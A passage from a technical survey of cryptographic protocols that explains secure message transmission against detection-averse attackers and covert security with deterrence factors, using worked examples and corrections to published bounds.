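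2. On any line, the first value minus twice the second plus the third is 0. The sender gets 1 and 2 instead, so it knows that someone has tampered, but not where. It takes the line through the first and third points of the second triple, whose value at zero is 3, and uses this as a mask. If the secret is 8, the masked secret is 8 + 3 = 11, which wraps to 0. The sender transmits the masked secret, the two check values and the entire first triple over all three channels.
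3. The receiver takes the majority of the three copies. It compares the first triple with what it originally sent and finds that an error of 1 on channel 3 produced the check value 1. The second check value is twice as large, so the error in the second triple must be 2 on the same channel. The receiver can now work out the mask, 3, and subtract it from 0 to recover 8.

The attacker reads everything in step 2 but learns nothing about the secret. It could already calculate the check values from its own changes, the first line is unrelated to the second, and one point on the second line is consistent with any value at zero. The majority vote in step 3 requires *t* < *n*/2.

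This security requires extra communication. Spini and Zémor's full protocol needs on the order of *n*² log *n* bits to transmit one secret bit. For long messages, Resch and Yuan (2023), in *Two-Round Perfectly Secure Message Transmission with Optimal Transmission Rate*, reduce the communication to about 2*n* symbols per symbol of the message. They also prove that two-round protocols can't use less, under an assumption that all known efficient ones satisfy.

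Some protocols add a public channel, which everyone can read but nobody can alter. In *On Optimal Secure Message Transmission by Public Discussion*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2009) describe such a protocol that works for any *t* < *n*, with perfect privacy and a small chance that the receiver gets the wrong message. That chance can't be zero, because Franklin and Wright proved that perfect reliability needs *t* < *n*/2 even with a public channel. Shi and colleagues also show that when *t* ≥ *n*/2, a protocol needs at least three rounds and must use the public channel in at least two of them.

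### An attacker who fears detection

Fujita and colleagues describe the attacker's interests with a game. It draws a message uniformly at random from the set *M* of possible messages, runs the protocol on it, and records three results:

- *guess* = 1 if the attacker names the message correctly at the end,
- *suc* = 1 if the receiver outputs the right message,
- *detect* = 1 if the sender or receiver announces that it has found tampering.

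The attacker's utility depends on these three outcomes. As in Byzantine agreement, a protocol is secure if some harmless strategy is a best response for the attacker. In the proofs, the harmless strategy is to leave the channels alone and guess the message at random.

An attacker is timid if its preferences meet two conditions. For the same *guess* and *detect*, it prefers the transmission to fail, and for the same *guess* and *suc*, it prefers to stay undetected. A strictly timid attacker also prefers an undetected success to a detected failure, so it would rather do nothing than break reliability and be caught. If the attacker can guess the message only by chance, four utilities are left:

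| | Tampering not detected | Tampering detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver does not output the message** | *u*₁ | *u*₃ |
| **Receiver outputs the message** | *u*₂ | *u*₄ |

For every timid attacker, *u*₁ is the highest and *u*₄ the lowest. A strictly timid attacker has *u*₂ > *u*₃, while other timid attackers may rank these two either way.

Neither condition requires the attacker to want to guess the message, although Fujita and colleagues describe timid attackers as wanting to violate privacy too. The omission doesn't affect their protocols, in which only reliability depends on the attacker's preferences. All of the protocols have perfect privacy against every strategy, so no attacker can guess the message with a probability above 1/|*M*|. Fear of detection could not protect privacy anyway, because reading a channel leaves no trace.

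Fujita and colleagues justify timidity by assuming that an attacker fears losing the channels it has corrupted. On this reading, the gap between *u*₂ and *u*₄ is the value to the attacker of being able to keep listening. Covert adversaries, who cheat only if they are likely enough to get away with it, also fear detection, but they want to learn private inputs, whereas these attackers want to disrupt delivery.

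### Three rounds with a public channel

Fujita and colleagues' protocol for timid attackers is the protocol of Shi and colleagues with an added alarm. The sender transmits a random key over every channel and combines all the keys with ⊕ into a mask for the message. The symbol ⊕ means adding two strings of bits position by position without carrying, so adding the same string twice cancels it. An attacker who misses even one key knows nothing about the mask, but one who changes a key leaves the receiver with the wrong mask. The protocol therefore checks each key with a hash function, which turns a long string into a short one of ℓ bits.

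1. For each channel *i*, the sender draws a random key *R*ᵢ as long as the message and a random string *r*ᵢ of ℓ bits, and sends both over that channel. The receiver gets *R*′ᵢ and *r*′ᵢ, which may be different.
2. For each channel, the receiver draws a random hash function *h*ᵢ and computes the tag *r*′ᵢ ⊕ *h*ᵢ(*R*′ᵢ). It announces the hash functions and tags on the public channel.
3. The sender computes *r*ᵢ ⊕ *h*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ) for each channel and marks the channel as bad if the two tags differ. On the public channel, it announces which channels are bad, together with *c* = *m* ⊕ (the keys from all the other channels).
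4. The receiver adds its own copies of those keys to *c* and obtains *m*.

If a string arrives with the wrong length, the receiver reports that channel as bad in step 2. In Fujita and colleagues' version, whoever finds a bad channel also announces "DETECT".

Privacy holds because at least one channel is inaccessible to the attacker. The key sent over that channel passes the check and becomes part of the mask. The tag for this key is public, but *r*ᵢ hides the hash value, and *r*ᵢ was sent only over the same channel.

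Reliability depends on the order of the steps. The attacker has to change the keys before the receiver draws the hash functions, so it can't choose a change that a particular function won't detect. With the hash functions that both papers use, a changed key passes the check with probability *p* = 2^(1−ℓ). The attacker can change at most *n* − 1 keys, so the receiver gets the wrong message with probability at most (*n* − 1) · *p*.

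### How long the hash has to be

Suppose the attacker changes the keys on *s* channels. There are three cases:

- The checks miss all the changes, with probability *p*^*s*. The receiver gets a wrong message without an alarm, and the attacker earns *u*₁.
- The checks find all the changes, with probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. The sender leaves those channels out, so the right message arrives, and the attacker earns *u*₄.
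- The checks find some changes and miss others. There is an alarm and the message is wrong, so the attacker earns *u*₃.

The expected utility of the attack is therefore at most

*U*(*s*) = *u*₁ · *p*^*s* + *u*₃ · (1 − *p*^*s* − (1 − *p*)^*s*) + *u*₄ · (1 − *p*)^*s*.

The attacker has no reason to tamper if *U*(*s*) ≤ *u*₂ for every *s* from 1 to *t*. Fujita and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that this holds if, for some α between 0 and *u*₂ − *u*₄,

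ℓ ≥ 1 + log₂ *t* + log₂((*u*₃ − *u*₄)/(*u*₂ − *u*₄ − α)) and ℓ ≥ 1 + (1/*t*) · log₂((*u*₁ − *u*₃)/α).

Their proof, however, covers only an attacker who changes the keys on exactly *t* channels. An attacker can do better by changing fewer, because the changes are then more likely to all escape detection. For example, when *t* = 9, *u*₁ = 1000, *u*₃ = 2, *u*₂ = 1, *u*₄ = 0 and α = ½, the two conditions require ℓ to be at least 6.2 and 2.2, so seven bits should be enough. But *p* is then 1/64, and an attacker who changes one key has an expected utility of 1000/64, or about 15.6, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

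Fujita and colleagues don't give a corrected bound, but one can derive it from the formula for *U*(*s*). For every *s* from 1 to *t*, *p*^*s* is at most *p*, and (1 − *p*)^*s* is at least 1 − *tp*. Substituting these values gives

*U*(*s*) ≤ *u*₄ + (*u*₁ − *u*₃) · *p* + *t* · (*u*₃ − *u*₄) · *p*.

The right-hand side is at most *u*₂ if the term with *u*₁ is at most α and the last term is at most *u*₂ − *u*₄ − α. Solving the second of these for ℓ gives the first printed condition unchanged. Solving the other gives ℓ ≥ 1 + log₂((*u*₁ − *u*₃)/α), which is the second printed condition with 1/*t* replaced by 1. Choosing the best α combines the two into a single condition:

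ℓ ≥ 1 + log₂[((*u*₁ − *u*₃) + *t* · (*u*₃ − *u*₄)) / (*u*₂ − *u*₄)].

For the attacker with *u*₁ = 1000, this requires eleven bits. The table shows what the attack pays, when doing nothing pays 1.

| Keys changed | *u*₁ = 1000, 7 bits | *u*₁ = 1000, 11 bits | *u*₁ = 3, 7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.63 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The last column is for a more modest attacker, with *n* = 10, *t* = 9, *u*₁ = 3, *u*₃ = 2, *u*₂ = 1 and *u*₄ = 0. Seven bits are more than enough to deter it. Six satisfy the combined condition, and an exact calculation of *U*(*s*) shows that even five are enough.

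By contrast, in a classical analysis of the same protocol with seven bits, a malicious attacker who changes all nine keys may succeed with probability up to 9/64, or about 14%. To reduce this bound to at most 2^(−40), the designer needs 9 · 2^(1−ℓ) ≤ 2^(−40), where ℓ is the number of bits, so at least 45 bits are required.

The extra 38 bits per hash matter mainly for short messages. According to Shi and colleagues' formula, sending a 128-bit message over ten channels puts about 3,000 bits on the public channel with the short hash and 14,000 with the long one. For a message of a million bits, the difference is about 3%. The longer hash also deters timid attackers with much more to gain. With the other utilities unchanged, 45 bits are enough for any *u*₁ up to about 17 trillion. A designer who can use 45-bit hashes gets a strong guarantee against malicious attackers and doesn't have to estimate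 *u*₁ closely.

The estimate of *u*₂ − *u*₄ also matters, since each halving of this gap adds one bit to the required hash length, and no length is enough if *u*₂ = *u*₄. The gap may shrink over time, because an attacker who expects to lose its channels tomorrow, or knows that today's message is the last one of interest, has little to lose from an alarm. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, because operators used to noisy lines may not act on a real detection. Otomo and Yasunaga, who call timid attackers "detection-averse", list false detections as a weakness of the earlier broadcast protocol against such attackers.

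### One round against a strictly timid attacker

A strictly timid attacker would rather let the message through than block it and be caught. The receiver therefore only has to detect tampering, and can then give up. Fujita and colleagues use this to build a one-round protocol that needs only one safe channel and no public channel.

The sender splits the message into *n* shares with a robust secret-sharing scheme and sends one share over each channel. As in Shamir's scheme, any *t* shares reveal nothing, but if someone changes the shared values, the receiver also notices with probability at least 1 − δ and outputs a failure symbol. Tampering then earns at most (1 − δ) · *u*₃ + δ · *u*₁, so the attacker has no reason to tamper if

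δ ≤ (*u*₂ − *u*₃)/(*u*₁ − *u*₃).

The scheme may miss half of all attacks when *u*₁ = 3, *u*₂ = 2 and *u*₃ = 1, but only one in 999 when *u*₁ = 1000 and the other two values stay the same.

The scheme adds a check number to Shamir's secret sharing, using a code by Cramer and colleagues. Suppose the message is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The sender draws a random number *x*, say 3, and computes *x*³ + 7*x* = 48, which equals 4 modulo 11. It then shares the message 7, the random number 3 and the check number 4. The receiver reconstructs them and repeats the calculation.

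Because Shamir's scheme is linear, the attacker can change its own shares to add any amounts to the three reconstructed numbers. But it doesn't know *x*. To turn the message into 8 without changing *x*, it must add exactly *x* to the check number, which it has a 1 in 11 chance of guessing. If it also shifts *x*, its changes pass only if *x* solves a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so the chance is at most 2 in 11. For a message of *d* numbers, each from a field of *q* elements, the chance is at most (*d* + 1)/*q*, provided that *d* + 2 isn't a multiple of the field's characteristic. With *d* = 1 and *q* = 2048, this is 1/1024, which is low enough for *u*₁ = 1000.

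The protocol also requires less communication than Resch and Yuan's two-round protocol. Each share consists of *d* + 2 numbers, so sending a long message takes slightly more than *n* symbols per message symbol, about half as many as their protocol uses.

However, the protocol can't deliver a message while anyone is interfering with it. If it is set up for *t* = *n* − 1, the receiver needs all *n* shares, so a single cut cable stops every message. A malicious attacker who controls one channel can also block every message indefinitely. The classical two-round protocol delivers the message even if an attacker controls almost half of the channels.

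### Why other timid attackers are harder to deter

If *u*₃ > *u*₂, the attacker will block the message even if doing so raises an alarm, so the one-round protocol fails. Fujita and colleagues prove that no protocol without a public channel is secure against every timid attacker when *t* ≥ *n*/2.

Suppose that *n* = 2*t*. The attacker picks half of the channels at random and simulates a second sender, with a random message *m*′, and a second receiver. On its channels, it swaps the traffic of the two runs, so that the real sender talks to the simulated receiver and the simulated sender talks to the real receiver. The real receiver now hears from two senders, one on each half of the channels, and they differ only in their messages. It can't tell which sender is real, so if the messages differ, it outputs the right one with probability at most one half. The two messages are the same with probability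 1/|*M*|. The receiver therefore fails to output *m* with probability at least

*f* = ½ · (1 − 1/|*M*|).

The worst case for the attacker is that the protocol always detects the attack. Even then, it earns at least *u*₄ + *f* · (*u*₃ − *u*₄), which is more than the harmless strategy earns if

*u*₂ − *u*₄ < *f* · (*u*₃ − *u*₄).

Fujita and colleagues write this condition as *u*₂ < *f* · *u*₃, which presupposes that *u*₄ is zero.

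Since *f* is just below one half for long messages, the proof applies only to attackers who gain more than twice as much from a detected failure as from an undetected success, both measured from *u*₄. It narrowly fails to cover the attacker with *u*₃ = 2, *u*₂ = 1 and *u*₄ = 0, because 2*f* is slightly less than 1. The theorem shows that no single protocol works for all timid attackers, but it doesn't rule out a protocol for those who prefer a detected failure to an undetected success by a smaller margin.

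A public channel prevents the attack because the sender and receiver can use it to agree on which channels are bad and leave them out. The message then usually arrives despite the tampering, so an attacker who is caught gets *u*₄, its lowest payoff, instead of *u*₃.

If the attacker controls fewer than *n*/2 channels, the receiver can identify the bad ones by majority vote, without a public channel. Fujita and colleagues give a one-round protocol in which the sender splits the message into shares so that fewer than half of them reveal nothing. Each channel *i* carries its own share, a random hash function and a tag for each of the other shares. The tags are masked, and the masks for the tags on share *i* travel over channel *i*, so the tags reveal nothing about the shares. The receiver should drop a share if the hash functions from more than half of the channels reject it, and recover the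 message from the rest. An attacker with fewer than half of the channels can't outvote the others to keep its altered shares or remove honest ones. For ten channels, *u*₁ = 3, *u*₂ = 1 and *u*₄ = 0, the protocol's bound requires eight-bit tags.

The next table compares these results with what is possible against a malicious attacker, including when the designer accepts a small chance of error.

| Setting | Malicious, perfect | Malicious, small error | Every timid attacker, perfect | Strictly timid, perfect |
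|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | *t* < *n*/3 | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n* |
| Two or more rounds | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n* |
| Three rounds and a public channel | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n* | *t* < *n* | *t* < *n* |

In every row, the threshold for timid attackers is the same as the threshold for malicious attackers with a small error. Ordinary timidity means that the attacker won't try to exploit the error, but it doesn't let a protocol tolerate more corrupted channels than a classical protocol with a small error. Strict timidity does raise the threshold when there is no public channel, but only if the attacker never considers blocking a message worth setting off an alarm.

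### Rival attackers who hold every channel

If one attacker controls all *n* channels, it can read everything the receiver reads, and no protocol can help. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Independent Rational Adversaries*, Yasunaga and Koshiba (2019) studied the case where two or more attackers divide the channels among themselves. Each attacker is timid and also likes to see its rivals caught. A protocol is secure if harmless behaviour by all of them is a Nash equilibrium.

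When one attacker considers tampering, the others are passive, and their channels work like honest ones. The single-attacker protocols therefore carry over, as long as alarms name the channel concerned:

- With a public channel, the three-round protocol works if each attacker holds at most *n* − 1 channels. The bound on the hash length in Fujita and colleagues' version of this result needs the same correction as before.
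- Without a public channel, the one-round protocol with voting works if each attacker holds fewer than half of the channels.
- If the attackers are strictly timid, another one-round protocol works when each holds at most *n* − 1 channels.

The protocol for strictly timid attackers must handle false accusations, because an attacker that controls most of the channels could alter its own hash functions or tags so that a rival's share fails the check. Under the intended rule, a failed check counts against both the channel that carried the share and the channel that carried the tag, and the receiver then rejects the message. The attacker therefore cannot frame a rival without exposing itself.

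All of these results assume that the attackers don't exchange what they read. Fujita and colleagues argue that the attackers won't cooperate because each wants to see the others caught. That may stop them from tampering together, but they can also pool their shares and reconstruct the message. Nobody could be caught doing this, because it involves no tampering. A Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude it either, because it only rules out gains from one attacker deviating alone.

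Yasunaga and Koshiba also allow one of the attackers to be malicious. If it holds *t*\* of the *n* channels, their one-round protocol requires *t*\* ≤ (*n* − 1)/3, and each rational attacker may hold no more than the smaller of (*n* − 1)/3 and (*n* − 1)/2 − *t*\* channels. With 31 channels, for example, rational attackers may hold up to five each if the malicious attacker holds ten, or up to ten each if it holds five. The sender splits the message so that more than a third of the shares determine it, which leaves enough redundancy to correct the malicious attacker's changes.

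The receiver in the published protocol corrects errors using all the shares, including those that the vote has rejected. This can fail if a rational attacker joins the attack. In the first example, the two attackers could change 15 shares, but the code corrects only 10 errors. The message would be lost, and a timid attacker with *u*₃ > *u*₂ would accept an alarm to achieve this. Dropping the rejected shares before correcting errors solves the problem, since at least 16 unaltered shares remain and 11 are enough to recover the message.

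### What the guessing game leaves out

The game draws the message uniformly at random and rewards the attacker only for guessing all of it. Fujita and colleagues point out that partial information still counts if it makes a correct guess more likely, but for long messages the effect is tiny. Suppose a trader sends a 128-bit order whose first bit means "buy" or "sell", and that tampering would reveal this bit at some risk of detection. Knowing the bit raises the chance of guessing the whole order from 2^(−128) to 2^(−127). Unless a correct guess is astronomically valuable, the attack isn't worth the risk in the game, even though a real attacker may want only that bit. The definition requires perfect privacy only against the harmless strategy, so it could classify this protocol as secure.

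Averaging over all messages can hide failures of reliability in the same way. A protocol might work well except for one message, "retreat", which an attacker can always destroy unnoticed. In the game, this message comes up with probability 1/|*M*|, so attacking it is hardly ever worth the risk. A real army might send only "attack" or "retreat", and its enemy would know that. The classical definition avoids this problem because, as Shi and colleagues observe, it guarantees the same privacy and reliability for every distribution of messages.

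Fujita and colleagues' protocols avoid both problems. They keep the message perfectly private against every strategy, and the chance of undetected tampering doesn't depend on the message. In the public-channel protocol, the attacker has to tamper before the sender uses the message, and the error bound for the robust sharing scheme holds even if the attacker knows the message. But anyone proving a new protocol secure under this definition would have to check these two properties separately.

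The game also treats all wrong messages alike. In the public-channel protocol, an attacker whose change to a key goes unnoticed can choose which bits of the message to flip. If it knows the format of a payment order, it may be able to change the amount or the account number, which is worth far more than garbling the text. A designer can account for this by setting *u*₁ to the value of the most profitable wrong message.

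Finally, the game counts a missing message as a success for the attacker, just like a wrong one. Yamashita and Yasunaga's game for broadcast does not count a failure symbol from an honest party as a wrong output, on the grounds that the parties can run the protocol again and that the symbol usually means someone has noticed the attack. With that convention, an attacker who is caught by the one-round sharing protocol would get *u*₄ instead of *u*₃. The protocol would then deter every timid attacker for any *t* < *n*, as long as δ ≤ (*u*₂ − *u*₄)/(*u*₁ − *u*₄), and the impossibility proof would no longer apply, because the receiver could safely give up whenever it heard two senders. The convention is reasonable for a message that can be sent again, such as a software update, but not for a warning that the attacker can make useless by delaying it.

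## Covert security: a guaranteed chance of catching a cheater

Timid attackers dislike detection by definition, and proofs about them rely on this. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a model that leaves the attacker's preferences out of the definition. A party may cheat in any way, but the honest parties catch it with at least a fixed probability ε, called the deterrence factor. The protocol's users must judge whether that risk is enough to discourage cheating. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, governments and other parties who would cheat if nobody noticed, but for whom exposure would be too embarrassing. They wanted a middle ground between semi-honest security, which is efficient but weak, and malicious security, which at the time was too slow for most uses.

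### Defining a chance of detection

Aumann and Lindell give several reasons for not limiting the definition of covert security to adversaries whose messages look like those of an honest party. A party that always sends 1 when the protocol calls for a random bit is cheating, but a single run contains no evidence of that. The limited definition would also provide no guarantee against an adversary who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of being caught.

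It doesn't work to demand that honest parties catch every cheater with probability ε either. An adversary who cheats in only 1% of runs gives them nothing to catch in the other 99%. The chance of detection therefore has to be relative to the amount of successful cheating. In the fuller journal version, Aumann and Lindell (2010) write the basic condition as

Pr[all honest parties name the same cheater] ≥ ε · |Pr[*D*(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[*D*(REAL) = 1]| − μ,

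where *D* is any feasible test for telling the real protocol from the ideal world, and μ is negligible. The difference between the two probabilities measures how far the attack goes beyond what the ideal functionality allows. If a protocol is secure against malicious adversaries, this difference is negligible, so the condition holds for every ε. The honest parties must also never name an innocent party, except with negligible probability, or a real cheater could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol.

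The adversary in this model is static. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, extend the definition to adaptive adversaries.

### What a caught cheater learns

Aumann and Lindell give three formulations, each strictly stronger than the one before. The condition above is the weakest, the "failed-simulation" formulation. It allows a cheater to make its risk of being caught depend on the honest party's secret. In oblivious transfer, for example, a sender holds two strings and a receiver obtains one of them without revealing which. A flawed protocol might let the sender spoil the second string, so that the receiver objects only if it chose that one. This protocol can still satisfy the formulation with ε = 1, because the receiver always catches the sender when the attack changes the outcome. But a sender who sees whether the receiver objects learns which string the receiver chose.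 If the sender is already 99% sure that the receiver wants the first string, it can confirm this with a 1% risk of being caught.

The "explicit-cheat" formulation adds a cheat instruction to the ideal functionality. The adversary must decide whether to use it before learning anything about the honest parties' inputs. If it cheats, it receives all of those inputs, and the trusted party then tosses a biased coin. With probability ε, the trusted party exposes the cheater. Otherwise, the cheating goes undetected, and the adversary may also choose the honest parties' outputs.

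In the "strong explicit-cheat" formulation, the trusted party tosses the coin first and hands over the inputs only if the cheating goes undetected.

| Formulation | What a cheater may know when caught | Can the risk depend on honest inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | secrets of the honest parties | yes |
| Explicit cheat | all honest inputs | no |
| Strong explicit cheat | nothing beyond its own data | no |

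Under the strong formulation, a deterrence factor negligibly close to 1 is equivalent to malicious security with abort, since cheating then achieves no more than stopping the protocol. This isn't true of the other two formulations, because a cheater who is caught still keeps what it has learned.

### Cut-and-choose with encrypted circuits

Aumann and Lindell's main protocol lets two parties, Alice and Bob, compute a function of their private inputs. It builds on Yao's protocol for semi-honest parties. Alice writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and "garbles" it by giving each wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypting every gate so that the keys for its inputs unlock only the key for the correct output. With one key per input wire, Bob can evaluate the circuit and learn the result, but no intermediate values. He gets the keys for his own input by oblivious transfer,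 so Alice doesn't learn his input.

Bob can't see what a garbled circuit computes, so a malicious Alice could send one that simply outputs his input. The covert version makes her prepare ℓ circuits and lets Bob inspect all but one:

1. Bob splits each bit of his input into *m* random bits that add up to it modulo 2. The circuit recombines them.
2. Bob obtains the keys for these shares in all ℓ circuits by oblivious transfer.
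3. Alice sends the ℓ garbled circuits. She also commits to the keys for her own input wires, so that she can reveal them later but can't change them.
4. Bob picks one circuit at random to keep, and Alice opens the others completely.
5. Bob checks that the opened circuits compute the right function and that their keys match those from step 2. If anything is wrong, or Alice doesn't answer, he declares her a cheater.
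6. Alice reveals the keys for her input to the remaining circuit, and Bob evaluates it.

If Alice garbles one circuit wrongly, Bob opens it with probability 1 − 1/ℓ. If she garbles two wrongly, he always opens at least one. Her input stays safe during the inspection because she reveals its keys only in step 6.

The shares in step 1 prevent the spoiled-string attack. Without them, Alice could spoil the key for 0 on one of Bob's input wires and learn his bit from whether he objects. With three shares per bit, she learns something about the bit only if she spoils a key for all three, and Bob then avoids the spoiled keys with probability at most 1/4. In general he avoids them with probability at most 2^(1−*m*). Alice can put the spoiled keys in a single circuit, however, so Bob must both receive a spoiled key and open that circuit. This is why the two chances multiply in Aumann and Lindell's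 formula:

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) · (1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

With a single share the formula gives ε = 0, as it should. The table gives some other values.

| Circuits ℓ | Shares per bit *m* | Deterrence factor ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.898 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.902 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.9 |

The oblivious transfers need at least the same deterrence factor. For comparison, Aumann and Lindell describe a protocol for malicious adversaries whose communication was proportional to a statistical parameter of at least 680. Researchers conjectured that they could reduce this parameter to 160.

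Because silence counts as cheating, an honest party whose machine crashes at the wrong moment might be mistaken for a cheater. Aumann and Lindell say that parties can save their state to disk and resume after a crash. They also give a variant that never blames a party for stopping, but it needs oblivious transfer with full malicious security.

### When detection is enough to deter

The theorem about this protocol covers every feasible strategy, including those of an attacker who doesn't mind being caught, and it contains no utility function. Covert security is a hybrid in that the cryptography guarantees a chance of detection, while a separate argument about incentives has to show that this chance deters the attacker from cheating.

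Suppose that undetected cheating earns Alice *g* more than honesty does, and that exposure leaves her *p* worse off than honesty. Her expected gain from cheating is (1 − ε) · *g* − ε · *p*, which is negative exactly when

ε > *g*/(*g* + *p*).

In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi derive the same condition in terms of the utilities of honesty, success and failure. With *g* = 10 and *p* = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or one quarter. If ε = 1/2, cheating has an expected value of 5 − 15 = −10. If ε = 1/5, the expected value is 8 − 6 = 2, so cheating is worthwhile. Two circuits and three shares per bit give ε = 0.375, which would be enough to deter Alice.

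When the number of shares is large, ε is close to 1 − 1/ℓ and the condition becomes ℓ > 1 + *g*/*p*, so the required number of circuits grows in proportion to the attacker's potential gain. If *g* rises to 1,000, Alice has to prepare at least 35 circuits, and if it rises to a million, more than 33,000. In Fujita and colleagues' protocol with a public channel, by contrast, the hash length grows only with the logarithm of the gain. Cut-and-choose with one unopened circuit is reasonable when the potential gain is modest, but malicious security is likely to take less computation when it is large.

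The condition also assumes that a caught cheater gains nothing, which only the strong formulation guarantees. Under the explicit-cheat formulation, Alice keeps Bob's data even when he catches her. If the data are worth 10 to her and the fine is 30, her expected gain from cheating is 10 − 30ε, so the ε needed to deter her rises from one quarter to one third. If the fine were less than 10, even certain detection would not deter her.

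A mistake about *g* or *p* does less damage here than a mistake about utilities did in Groce and colleagues' consensus protocol, where an attacker with the wrong preferences could break correctness every time. Bob still catches a misjudged Alice with probability ε. But when he doesn't catch her, "all bets are off", as Faust, Hazay and colleagues write in *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, and he has no protection at all.

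### Repeated runs, and an attacker who needs one success

Repetition alone doesn't change the threshold. Suppose Alice cheats in every run until Bob catches her and refuses to deal with her again. She expects (1 − ε)/ε successes and loses *p* once, so her expected total gain is *g* · (1 − ε)/ε − *p*. This is negative under the same condition as before. With ε = 1/2, *g* = 10 and *p* = 30, she expects one success and a net loss of 20. Aumann and Lindell's composition theorem supports this calculation by showing that a sequence of protocols has a deterrence factor at least as high as the lowest among them.

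However, if Alice fears only losing Bob's future business, the penalty shrinks as the last run approaches, as it does with timid attackers.

An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly and need only one success, for example to steal a password. Alice expects ε/(1 − ε) failures before she succeeds, so if she loses *p* with each failure, the threshold is again *g*/(*g* + *p*). But she can lose her reputation only once. If she loses 30 the first time she is caught and nothing after that, she can keep trying until she succeeds and gains 10. Her expected gain is 10 − 30ε, so the threshold is one third. With ε = 1/2, she is still better off honest, but if she attacks anyway, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%.

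A single successful cheat can also bring profit over many rounds. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study committees that jointly hold a key for decrypting hidden data, such as blockchain transactions whose order isn't fixed yet. If enough members collude, they can sell an outsider the ability to decrypt. The paper proves that a penalty deters the sale if and only if it covers the discounted value of all the rounds that a single leak opens. If each round is worth 10 and the same key protects twelve rounds, the penalty without discounting must be at least 120, twelve times what a single round would require. If investigators trace the leak only half of the time, the penalty must be 240, since the sellers keep their payment whether or not they are caught.

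Changing the key every round reduces the required penalty to the value of one round, as long as the members can't leak anything that opens later rounds. This is often more practical than raising the penalty, because a designer can limit how long a secret stays useful without knowing much about the attacker.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

If nobody can impose a penalty, then *p* = 0 and the threshold is 1, so a party gains by cheating at any deterrence factor below 1. In Asharov and Orlandi's example, a powerful company cheats a private citizen, who knows what happened but can't prove it because she could have fabricated the record of the run herself. Conversely, if parties could suffer a penalty but the protocol can't detect cheating, then ε = 0 and the size of the penalty makes no difference. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski et al.,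 2025) describes active attacks on training protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties, and so challenges the argument that fear for their reputation will keep participants honest.

Asharov and Orlandi's remedy, published in 2012, is covert security with public verifiability. An honest party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anyone can check. It has to meet three requirements:

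- Accountability: whenever an honest party detects cheating, its certificate identifies the cheater, except with negligible probability.
- Defamation-freeness: no feasible adversary can produce a valid certificate against an honest party, except with negligible probability.
- Privacy: the certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's input, even to the cheater.

Even if Alice signs every message, she can avoid leaving proof that she cheated. Once Bob announces which circuits he wants to open, she can see whether he will find the bad one and, if so, stop answering. Bob then has good reason to suspect her, but no signed evidence. A carelessly designed certificate of cheating might also contain a key that decrypts the victim's own data.

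Asharov and Orlandi solve the first problem with signed oblivious transfer. For each circuit that Bob might keep, Alice enters the openings of all the others. Bob receives one of these sets with her signature, and she doesn't learn which. She therefore has to decide whether to cheat before she knows what he will inspect. The signature also covers Bob's choice. Otherwise, Alice could enter the same harmless set in every position, and Bob could not prove that he had asked for a different one. The scheme requires a public list of everyone's signature verification keys.

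Public evidence can reduce the number of circuits the protocol needs by increasing the penalty for cheating. Suppose that *g* = 100 and that Alice loses 30 if she loses Bob's trust. The threshold is 100/130, or about 0.77, which takes at least five circuits. If she loses 300 from public exposure, the threshold falls to one quarter and two circuits are enough. Asharov and Orlandi's construction needs about 1/(1 − ε) circuits, which is ten for ε = 0.9, so their estimate of a roughly 1/ε slowdown compared with a semi-honest protocol can't be right for it.

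Later work extended the idea beyond garbled circuits. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin) gives general methods for converting semi-honest two-party protocols. In one of them, Alice and Bob each simulate *m* imaginary parties and split their inputs among them. Each then secretly inspects *t* of the other's imaginary parties. To cheat, a player must make at least one of their own imaginary parties misbehave, so the inspection catches the cheating with probability *t*/*m*. The inputs stay hidden because *t* is smaller than *m*.

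### Automatic financial penalties

A certificate of cheating deters only parties who care about the identity it exposes, and on the internet a cheater may be able to discard that identity and create another. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues therefore require every party to pay a deposit before the protocol starts. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, acts as the judge. If it determines that a party cheated, it destroys that party's deposit without compensating the victim.

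Blockchains charge for each step of a contract, so having the judge repeat the whole protocol would be far too expensive. In Faust and colleagues' design, the judge has to recompute only one message, and a further search can narrow the dispute to a single gate. For protocols without a shared record of messages, the accuser and the accused first search for the earliest message on which they disagree.

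The condition for deterrence implies that the deposit must exceed *g* · (1 − ε)/ε. For *g* = 10, this is 10 when ε = 1/2 and 30 when ε = 1/4. A designer may want cheating to cost at least some margin δ, in case the estimate of *g* is too low. The deposit then has to be at least ((1 − ε) · *g* + δ)/ε, which is 20 for *g* = 10, ε = 1/2 and δ = 5. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) proves a general result of this kind, in which payments on the order of 1 + δ/ε per party make honesty rational. The proof assumes that parties are risk-neutral and that everything they care about has a price in money. A deposit can't deter a party who values the other side's secret at more than any sum the protocol could reasonably demand.

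### The price of covert security today

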